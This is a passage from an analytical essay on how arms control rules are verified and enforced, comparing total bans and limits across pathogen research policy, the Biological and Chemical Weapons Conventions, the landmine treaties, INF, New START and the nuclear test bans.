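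Scientists disagree about how the policy will work. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, as warning that it could be too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told the same reporters that it aims to chill all research on infectious disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* cites a similar objection from the American Society for Microbiology, that the policy's broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks. The 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

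Enforcement starts with applicants for federal life sciences money, who must attest in writing whether their proposed work meets the definition. If it might, an independent body reviews the project to make sure it does not. That body may also audit a random sample of up to 25 per cent of the negative answers each year, so a false answer has at most a one-in-four chance of selection. If an institution submits four false answers, the chance that the audit selects at least one is at most 1 − 0.75^4, or about 68 per cent. The auditors would then have to recognise the answer as false, which is difficult when experts disagree about the definition.

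A laboratory can lose its current funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years, which is a heavy penalty if it depends on grants. These penalties can also apply to a researcher who fails to recognise and report an unintended dangerous result. Anyone who obtains such a result must stop work immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours.

The policy has little control over privately funded research. Institutions with federal life sciences funding must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but the policy only encourages companies without such funding to follow similar procedures. Stopping all of this research in the United States would require a new law. Even for federally funded research, the system is not yet complete. Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their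 review committees.

### The gene-edited babies

Chinese rules from 2003 forbade scientists from starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo. He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, did so anyway, using a forged ethics certificate. Journalists, rather than inspectors, discovered his work in November 2018 through documents that his team had posted in a public register of medical trials. He then announced in online videos that twin girls had been born.

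In December 2019, a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. The 2003 rules had no criminal penalty, so the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

The authorities could prove this violation because He Jiankui announced his work to get scientific credit. Someone who did the same for a paying client would have good reason to keep quiet, and an edited child looks like any other. The punishment also came too late to prevent the births. The twins had already been born, and a third child was born in 2019 from a pregnancy that began before the announcement.

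### A weapons treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Nearly 190 states now belong to it. They may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, or weapons designed to deliver them.

The treaty has no inspectors, partly because the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, judging that it could do without them, and Western governments doubted that inspection would work. A tank that grows microbes for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so inspectors can't tell from the equipment alone what it is for. They also can't rely on weighing stocks, as they do with nuclear material, because a laboratory can regrow whatever is missing. A state that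 suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the 1970s that appeared to be a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. When American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991, they saw much that looked like weapons work, but their hosts gave a peaceful explanation for it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia then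 agreed to further visits, but these ended within a few years and never included its military biological laboratories.

Iraq is better evidence for what inspectors can do. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors in Iraq had far wider powers than any arms treaty gives, yet Iraq still concealed its biological weapons programme for four years. The inspectors made progress by tracing purchases. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow microbes, far more than its hospitals needed, and could not account for some 17 tonnes. In July 1995 it admitted producing biological weapons. Its lack of an innocent explanation for the imports mattered more than anything inspectors saw in its fermentation tanks. But few countries would accept inspectors with such powers unless they had lost a war, and a country with a large drug industry could explain similar purchases more easily.

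Members of the convention began negotiating a verification system in 1995. The draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that the visits would not catch cheaters but would expose defence work and commercial secrets. Supporters answered that a cheater who has to keep a false declaration consistent through years of visits runs more risk than one who declares nothing. The talks collapsed, and no later round has produced an inspectorate.

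In 2022 the convention's members set up a new working group with verification on its agenda. The group had not agreed on a verification system by the end of 2025, though it can continue until the next review conference, due by 2027. Every decision needs consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system. AI might improve the analysis of trade records or satellite images, but it would not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory.

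Defenders of the treaty reply that it has changed what governments will do openly. The United States once openly ran a biological weapons programme, but today no government claims a right to have one. The Soviet Union had to disguise its programme, which meant trusting parts of the secret to thousands of people, any of whom could defect, as Pasechnik did. In 2022, Russia brought a complaint under the convention accusing the United States of weapons work in Ukraine, although the Security Council rejected its proposal for an investigation.

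It is hard to know how much of this restraint the treaty caused. Biological weapons are slow and unpredictable and can infect the side that uses them, so many governments might have avoided them anyway. The State Department still assesses that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes. The convention does oblige members to prohibit the same activities within their own territory, and they can enforce those prohibitions without international inspectors. Under the American law that does this, a person who develops a biological weapon can go to prison for life.

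## Landmines: design requirements against a total ban

An anti-personnel mine, unlike a tank for growing microbes, has no civilian use, so anyone who finds one knows what it is for. A 1996 treaty lets armies use anti-personnel mines that meet certain design requirements, while a 1997 treaty bans all anti-personnel mines. Neither treaty provides for routine inspections, which makes the two easier to compare.

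### The 1996 design requirements

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person touches or approaches them, and many still work decades after a war. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, contains rules meant to make these mines easier to find and shorter-lived. It is part of a United Nations convention on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm.

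To be detectable, a mine must give ordinary mine detectors a signal at least as strong as that from a single 8-gram piece of iron. Manufacturers have had to build the source of this signal into every mine since January 1, 1997, and armies can attach metal to older mines before laying them.

The lifespan rule requires two mechanisms. The first blows the mine up after a set time, and at most 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. The second is a back-up that disables any mine left over, for example when its battery runs down. With both in place, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If an aircraft scatters 10,000 mines that only just meet the standard, the numbers that could still be live are:

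After 30 days: 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000

After 120 days: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

To cut the number of working mines from 1,000 to 10, the back-up has to disable 99 per cent of the mines that failed to self-destruct. Those 990 disabled mines stay in the ground with their explosive inside, and a clearance team has to treat every one as live.

The lifespan rule covers all anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, but an army may lay long-lived mines by hand if it fences, marks and guards the field and clears it before leaving. If an enemy attack drives the army out, these duties lapse until it regains the ground. Countries could also delay the lifespan rule for their older mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect. Belarus made a declaration under this clause in 2004, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

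### The 1997 ban

The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines outright rather than setting design requirements for them. Its members promise never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer these mines, or help anyone else do so. Each member must destroy its stocks within four years of the treaty taking effect for it, though it may keep the minimum number of mines it needs for training in detection and clearance. It must also clear its mined land within ten years, but a majority of members can extend this deadline by up to ten years at a time. Members report their stocks, mined areas and progress to the United Nations every year.

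Under the total ban, a member that suspects another of a violation can ask for an explanation, which is due within 28 days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, a meeting of the members can vote by majority to send up to nine experts, who can arrive on 72 hours' notice and stay for up to 14 days. The host may restrict access to sensitive areas, but must then try to show its compliance in another way. No country has a veto, unlike in the Security Council, which hears complaints about biological weapons. Amended Protocol II, which sets the design requirements, provides only for annual reports and consultations.

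### Testing another army's mines

A clearance team that finds a mine can check whether it meets the metal requirement by passing a detector over it and comparing the signal with that of an 8-gram piece of iron.

The failure rate is much harder to check. Suppose a laboratory scatters a batch of mines, waits 120 days and finds that none still works. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000, it must have tested about 3,000 mines, since 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. Only the maker or the army that owns the mines is likely to have that many to spare, and an inspector can't buy another army's mines from a dealer the way NHTSA buys cars.

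Investigators cannot tell whether an army complied just by counting live mines on a battlefield, because they also need to know how many it laid. Ten live mines after 120 days are within the limit if the army scattered 10,000, but ten times over it if the army scattered 1,000. The protocol requires the army to record how many mines it laid and when, but lets it withhold those records from its enemy while either side has forces on the other's territory.

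| Evidence | Under Amended Protocol II | Under the Ottawa Convention |
|---|---|---|
| A mine in a member's arms depot | No violation, since owning mines is legal | A violation, unless the mine is for training or the destruction deadline has not passed |
| A newly laid mine with too little metal | A violation by whoever laid it | A violation if a member laid it |
| A scattered mine that still works after 130 days | Not proof, since one in 1,000 may survive | A violation if a member laid it |

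A single mine or photograph therefore proves more under the ban than under the design requirements, which fits the wider argument in arms control that a total ban is easier to verify than a limit. But under either treaty, investigators can rarely tell from a mine in the ground who laid it. Thailand and Cambodia both belong to the Ottawa Convention. Since July 2025, Thailand has accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denies. The border is full of mines from earlier wars, so finding one there does not prove that Cambodia laid new ones. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on compliance to the mine ban treaty intersessional meeting* (2026) calls for the two countries to investigate together, with neutral outsiders where appropriate.

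Amended Protocol II might help with such cases, because it requires newer mines to be marked with their country of origin, production date and lot number. The date can show that a mine was made too recently to be left over from an old war. However, the markings identify the maker, not the soldier who laid the mine.

### The record of the ban

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of campaign groups, partly makes up for the lack of inspectors by publishing a yearly survey, Landmine Monitor. According to the survey's *Major Findings* (2025), 94 members of the Ottawa Convention have finished destroying their stocks, a total of over 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine still had stocks long after their deadlines of 2008 and 2010. Another 62 members lawfully keep mines for training and research, and two of them, Bangladesh and Finland, each kept more than 12,000. The convention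 sets no number for this exception, so members can stretch the limits of even a ban on possession. No one routinely searches for undeclared stocks.

The survey lists 12 countries that make, develop or acquire anti-personnel mines, or have not ruled out doing so. None of them has joined the ban. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing or developing mines. Recorded trade is small. The United States announced two transfers to Ukraine in late 2024, despite its 1992 moratorium on exports, and Iran has advertised mines for sale.

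Russia and Myanmar, which have not joined the ban treaty, have used mines extensively, and Iran and North Korea have reportedly used them along their borders. Armed groups used mines in 13 countries, ten of which are members of the treaty. Many of these groups build their own mines, and improvised mines caused more casualties in 2024 than factory-made ones. Design requirements have little effect on people who make mines in workshops, and a treaty between governments has not stopped them either.

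The clearance charity Mines Advisory Group's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 per cent more than the year before. The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, together half the total. Neither country has joined the ban. The count is a poor measure of compliance because it includes victims of old shells and of mines that armies laid before the treaty existed.

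Members have been much slower to clear land than to destroy stocks. Of the 32 with clearance deadlines, 26 have been clearing land for 20 years or more, and only five members have finished since 2014. Most of the delay is lawful, because the other members keep granting extensions. Clearance also takes longer because teams first have to find the mines, often with too little money and sometimes during a war, while a stockpile can be destroyed in a single job at a place the army already controls. In 2025, clearance teams worldwide cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

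Amended Protocol II has no comparable monitor, so nobody can compare its compliance rate with the ban's. The comparison would be unfair anyway, because governments chose which treaty to join. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, South Korea and the United States accepted the design requirements but not the ban. Many of the governments that joined the ban had little need for mines, which must explain some of their good record. Mitchell raised the same problem about environmental treaties.

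American behaviour complicates this explanation. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that before its transfers to Ukraine the United States had largely followed the ban without joining it, making no new anti-personnel mines and using them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. The stigma that the treaty created may have influenced the United States, or the American army may not have needed the weapon.

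### Five lawful exits

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, notified the United Nations in the summer of 2025 that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention. A member may withdraw if it gives six months' notice and explains its reasons. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December, and Finland followed on January 10, 2026. Poland's withdrawal took effect on February 20, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The treaty has also gained a few members, and now has 162.

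None of the five states that left broke the treaty by doing so. Enforcement concerns what members do while a rule binds them, so a treaty could have perfect compliance until its last member left. Withdrawals can even raise the compliance rate, since the members most tempted to cheat often have the most reason to leave.

A country that leaves the ban lawfully still gives its neighbours more warning than one that cheats. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed more than a million mines. Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026) reports that Finland now plans to buy a million new ones. The government announced its withdrawal in April 2025, expects production to begin by 2028 and will receive the full order in the 2030s, which gives its neighbours years of warning. Had Finland secretly kept its old stock, the breakout time would have been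 close to zero. Destroying the mines made the ban slow to reverse, although Finland could shorten the wait by buying abroad.

### Ukraine's suspension

If a member is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period runs out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. This clause keeps the ban in force when members are most tempted to break it, but it also gives a country that expects a war a reason to leave early.

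Ukraine, which Russia invaded in 2022, was still a member. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention, arguing that the invasion had fundamentally changed its circumstances. The treaty has no provision for suspension. At their meeting that December, which Ukraine did not attend, the other members rejected the suspension and affirmed that Ukraine's obligations continue.

The evidence that Ukraine has broken them is substantial but incomplete. Human Rights Watch cites an allegation of use in 2022 that Ukraine promised to investigate, news reports showing its soldiers with American mines in early 2025, and social media posts suggesting that people in Ukraine now manufacture mines for the army. It says these would be clear violations "if confirmed". The research group Mine Action Review, in Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025), treats Ukraine's use as established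 and calls it a grave breach.

The American transfers to Ukraine show that a total ban can make a suspected violation easier to detect without making other governments willing to penalize it. Washington described the mines as "non-persistent", meaning that they stop working after a limited time. Amended Protocol II, to which Ukraine and the United States both belong, allows such mines if they meet its standards, so a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier holding one would not be evidence of a violation. Under the Ottawa Convention, the same photograph would be evidence that Ukraine acquired a banned weapon. The convention's other members have urged Ukraine to engage with them but have imposed no penalty, and few governments would want to punish a country for how it defends itself against an invasion.

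### Whether a design rule would have held

The armies that want mines back argue that conditions have changed. Finland has a small population to defend its border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, and a minefield slows attackers and needs few soldiers. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, finds several causes for Finland's decision, including political shifts in Finland and the United States. It gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the fighting in Ukraine. Finnish officials say the mines will stay in warehouses in peacetime.

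Campaigners answer that a mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties in 2025. Overton (2026) argues in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* that the purchase endangers civilians and erodes the protections the treaty built up. Campaigners also reject self-destructing mines as a compromise, because they are as indiscriminate as other mines until they stop working.

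In one sense the design rule held better than the ban, because the five countries that left the ban are still bound by Amended Protocol II. But the protocol requires much less of them. It lets Finland store a million mines and, in a war, lay long-lived ones by hand in fenced and guarded fields. If it had been the only treaty, Finland would have had no reason to leave it and would not have had to destroy its first million mines.

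A stricter design rule, with a 30-day limit and no exception for fenced fields, would have been harder to follow. An army on a static front would have had to replace its mines every month, and its government might well have left that treaty too.

There is also no good evidence that the design rule restrains an army at war. Russia is a party to Amended Protocol II and has laid mines across Ukraine since 2022. Investigators can identify models that have no self-destruct mechanism, but to prove a violation they must also show that Russian troops laid the mines outside a guarded field. That is difficult while Russia still controls much of the mined land.

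The ban still affects the countries that left it, because some of their allies remain members. Sweden is still a member and strictly interprets its duty not to assist with mines, although its forces plan to fight alongside Finland's. According to the Swedish study, this is likely to be a particular difficulty for the two armies, and the allies should find a solution quickly.

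## Missiles, nuclear tests and chemical weapons: limits against zero

Arms control negotiators have long argued, as the landmine treaties illustrate, that one confirmed sighting proves a violation of a total ban, while an inspector enforcing a limit has to count or measure. Governments have tried both limits and total bans on missiles and nuclear tests, and a total ban on chemical weapons. A single sighting did prove more under the bans, but each ban had a boundary, such as the range of a missile or the size of an explosion, and disputes tended to arise over cases near that boundary.

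### The argument for zero

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union spent years negotiating limits on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, the United States proposed a limit of 140 launchers for each side in Europe at the end of 1985. At a summit in Reykjavik the next year, the two leaders agreed on none in Europe and 100 elsewhere.

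The American negotiator Maynard Glitman preferred zero everywhere, partly because it would be easier to check. In an interview published by ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' oral histories, he explains that if a treaty allows 100 missiles, inspectors must make sure the next one they see is not the 101st, whereas if it allows none, any missile they see is a violation. These missiles rode on trucks, so inspectors could easily have counted one twice or missed it. A total ban also closes the bases and training grounds where an army could hide illegal missiles among legal ones.

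Governments also used the argument to serve other interests. Edward Rowny, another American negotiator, recalls in an oral history by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that Japan and China pressed the Soviet Union to accept zero worldwide. They pointed out that zero was easier to verify and did not stress that Soviet missiles in Asia could hit them.

Glitman's argument is about what a sighting proves, but it also matters how much harm a missed weapon can do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that is tempted to arm in secret. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, which brings the state a gain of G. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. Success or detection ends the agreement, and the state loses S, its reward for complying. Without the discounting of later payoffs, the state complies if

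[λ + (1 − λ) × τ] × S ≥ λ × G − k

This resembles Becker's deterrence condition, except that the penalty is the loss of the agreement rather than a fine. Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 20 and k is 2. The rival must then detect at least a third of attempts if G is 100, and about 89 per cent if G is 200.

A few hidden nuclear weapons give a country a larger advantage when its rival has none than when its rival has a hundred, so Coe and Vaynman conclude that a limit of a hundred needs less monitoring than a ban. Although a ban makes each sighting stronger evidence of a violation, it also makes each missed weapon more dangerous. The danger from missed intermediate-range missiles was modest because both superpowers were keeping thousands of long-range nuclear weapons. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, call these long-range weapons "strategic insurance"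 and count them among the reasons both sides could accept having no intermediate-range missiles.

### Inspecting a banned class of missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. The treaty took effect in June 1988, and within three years the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

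Inspectors checked each side's declared stocks, watched the missiles being destroyed and returned to former missile sites at short notice. They also kept a permanent watch at the gates of one factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, no longer made the banned SS-20, but it still assembled the SS-25, a legal long-range missile with a very similar first stage. Even with a limit of zero, inspectors needed a way to tell the two missiles apart, so they measured vehicles leaving the plant and X-rayed missile containers large enough to hold an SS-20.

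Such checks can reveal more than the treaty requires. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An inspector who enters a base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Each state therefore limits how intrusive an inspection it will accept. If a state refuses any inspection that would raise τ above 0.5, the agreement that needs a detection probability of a third can still work, but the one that needs 89 per cent cannot.

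The INF negotiations nearly failed for this reason. In the first round, from 1981 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. The United States then designed a narrower system, with access to one production plant and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a legal one.

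Soviet leaders also changed their minds, deciding that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military strength. By 1987, most proposals for even more intrusive inspections came from the Soviet side, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

No such compromise emerged in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the late 1990s although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden the weapons. But that office also guarded Saddam, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether inspections would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

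### The missile that flew too far

The INF ban ended in a dispute over the range of one Russian missile, the 9M729. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* sets out the American case. The treaty allowed a country to test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a truck. Neither test alone proved a violation, but together they gave Russia a truck-launched missile that could fly a distance the treaty prohibited.

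Russia denied having such a missile until the United States published its name, and then denied that it could fly that far. In January 2019 it showed journalists what it described as parts of the system and put the range at 480 kilometres. Seeing the hardware did not settle how far the missile could fly. For a missile near the range limit, the ban worked like a performance standard, and Russia controlled the tests.

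Another missile had caused the same problem in 1987. The Soviet Union said its SS-23 flew less than 500 kilometres, but agreed to destroy it anyway. Deep Cuts' *Rising from the Ashes* notes that the argument over its inclusion never fully subsided.

The right to inspect had expired in 2001. Christopher Blair and Joshua Schwartz argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) that Russia would have found the violation harder to deny if inspectors had confirmed it. Inspectors could, for example, have measured the fuel tank to estimate the missile's range. But they would have needed access to the right missile, whose existence Russia was hiding.

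The United States first raised the matter with Russia in 2013, accused it publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. NIPP (2026), which is critical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In this case Washington eventually acted by withdrawing, which also freed Russia from the ban.

Better evidence of the range came later, from the war in Ukraine. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian official saying Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August of that year. A military source said one flew more than 1,200 kilometres. Reuters also examined pictures of fragments marked 9M729 from a village over 600 kilometres from Russian territory. If the Ukrainian account is right, the missile could fly at least twice as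 far as the treaty had allowed, though the treaty had ended by the time of these strikes.

### Counting warheads under New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited long-range nuclear weapons instead of banning them. The United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

Satellites can count silos and submarines, but they cannot see how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone. The two sides therefore exchanged lists and gave each missile and bomber its own identification number. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base with deployed weapons. The hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile to check. Covers over the warheads hid their design. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, the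 sampling formula for nuclear inspections gives ten random checks about a 65 per cent chance of exposing a violation. To gain a military advantage from extra warheads, a country would have had to put them on many missiles, which would have made discovery more likely.

The limit could therefore be checked as long as both sides cooperated. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in February 2023. Russia still promised to keep to the numerical limits. The State Department's report on 2024 said that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year, but that the United States could not tell. This is the uncertainty Glitman wanted to avoid. The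 case also supports Coe and Vaynman, because a few warheads above 1,550 would hardly change the balance of power.

Some limits can be verified without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman point to the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which capped the size and number of large warships. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so governments could count them using spies and newspaper reports. The same governments failed to agree on limits for aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers.

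### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 forbade underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from the earth tremors they caused. For the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, seismologists later used the relation

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(Y)

where m is the seismic magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. A 150-kiloton test there should measure about 6.08. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. A reading of 5.86 implies 75 kilotons and a reading of 6.31 implies 300, so an error of 0.23 either way halves or doubles the estimate.

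Suppose that 95 per cent of estimates fall within a factor of two of the true yield. A government that alleges a violation whenever the estimate exceeds the legal limit of 150 kilotons will do so wrongly for half of all tests at exactly that limit. If it waits for an estimate above 300 kilotons, it will wrongly allege a violation for only about one in 40 of those tests, but will miss half of all tests at twice the limit.

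The rock under the test site caused a larger error. Hot rock beneath the American site in Nevada absorbs more of the signal, so the relation there is roughly m = 3.92 + 0.81 × log10(Y). An analyst applying the Nevada formula to a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test would have estimated its yield at about 470 kilotons. American analysts knew they had to correct for the difference, but disagreed about how much.

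From 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit. Many seismologists thought the correction for geology was too small, and in 1986 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) lowered its estimates. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with the limit. The accusations probably resulted more from the method of measurement than from Soviet cheating.

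The treaty required both sides to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, which would have reduced the problem. But the exchange was due only after ratification, which took 16 years. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site, using a cable buried close to the bomb. A new protocol then allowed such measurements for large tests. The treaty took effect in December 1990, less than two months after the last Soviet test.

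### A ban on every nuclear explosion

Under a ban on all nuclear tests, inspectors only have to show that a nuclear explosion took place, not whether its yield was 75 or 300 kilotons. For large explosions this is much easier than measuring the yield, but small ones can look like earthquakes or mining blasts.

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from its own territory, ships, aircraft and satellites, but it left out underground tests. Neither side tested in the banned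 places again, though some of their underground tests leaked radioactive material across borders, which the treaty also forbade.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 covers underground tests. A worldwide network of stations monitors tremors and sound waves and samples the air for radioactive particles. In 2006 it detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton.

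Tests below that size are harder to find. By the formula for the Soviet site, a one-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 4.5 and a ten-ton test about 3. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so analysts looking for the smaller test have about 30 times as many natural events to sort through. A country could also set off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which can weaken the signal up to about 70-fold. A one-kiloton test could then look like one of about 14 tons.

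Tiny nuclear explosions can help an experienced nuclear power check an existing design, but are much less useful to a country developing a powerful new weapon. The ban therefore makes militarily important violations easier to prove, but leaves room for disputes over very small ones. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* describes an American report that raised concerns about Russia's compliance. Reuters notes that in October 2025 President Trump ordered the military to resume nuclear testing, citing other countries' programmes.

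On-site inspections could help settle such accusations, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force, and that requires 44 named countries to ratify it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test explosion between 1999 and 2025. Something other than the threat of inspection must explain most of that restraint.

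### Chemical weapons and civilian industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a class of weapons whose ingredients are common in civilian industry. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention uses a similar definition but has no inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the chemical treaty and sorts the most important chemicals into three lists.

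| List | Example | Civilian use | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost none | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Sites above a set quantity must declare it and accept inspections |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a choking gas | Plastics | Producers must declare output above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors visit some of the larger sites |

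For most factories, the ban works as a mandate to file declarations, keep records and admit inspectors. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year among roughly 5,000 sites, visiting the riskier ones more often. Inspectors compare the plant and its records with its declaration. They may take samples, and can set their instruments to report only chemicals on the treaty's lists. This protects trade secrets, much as the sensor at the missile factory protected legal missiles.

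Eight countries declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Inspectors watched the destruction, which the United States completed in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. As with landmine stocks, the destruction is strong evidence that the declared weapons are gone, but weak evidence that no undeclared ones remain. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, but Britain found that Russian agents used an undeclared nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018.

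Any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory to look for undeclared weapons, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop it. No member has ever used this power. A search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, and the accused could move the evidence or demand an inspection in return.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy, but it had not declared everything. International investigators found that its air force used sarin again in 2017, in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

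Investigators also found that Syrian helicopters dropped chlorine on several towns. Chlorine is not on any of the lists, because cities need it to clean drinking water. Since a stockpile of chlorine doesn't prove a violation, investigators had to use samples, witnesses and the remains of cylinders to prove that it was used as a weapon, sometimes without access to the site.

The attacks continued after investigators proved that Syria was responsible. In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of their investigation. OPCW members then voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and, with Britain and France, in 2018. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have had links to the programme, several times as many as Assad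 had declared. The new government has let inspectors visit suspected sites.

### Telling weapons from civilian goods

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that how easily a technology can be controlled depends on its distinguishability, or how easily its military uses can be told apart from civilian ones, and its integration, or how widely armed forces and industry use it. A battleship is easy to recognise, while an armed drone may resemble a civilian one. Inspectors need to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

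Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies used as weapons or to carry them. Five changed category over time, which gives 29 cases.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, including long-range rockets since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and artillery. Agreements rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Agreements need close inspection | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Agreements almost always fail |

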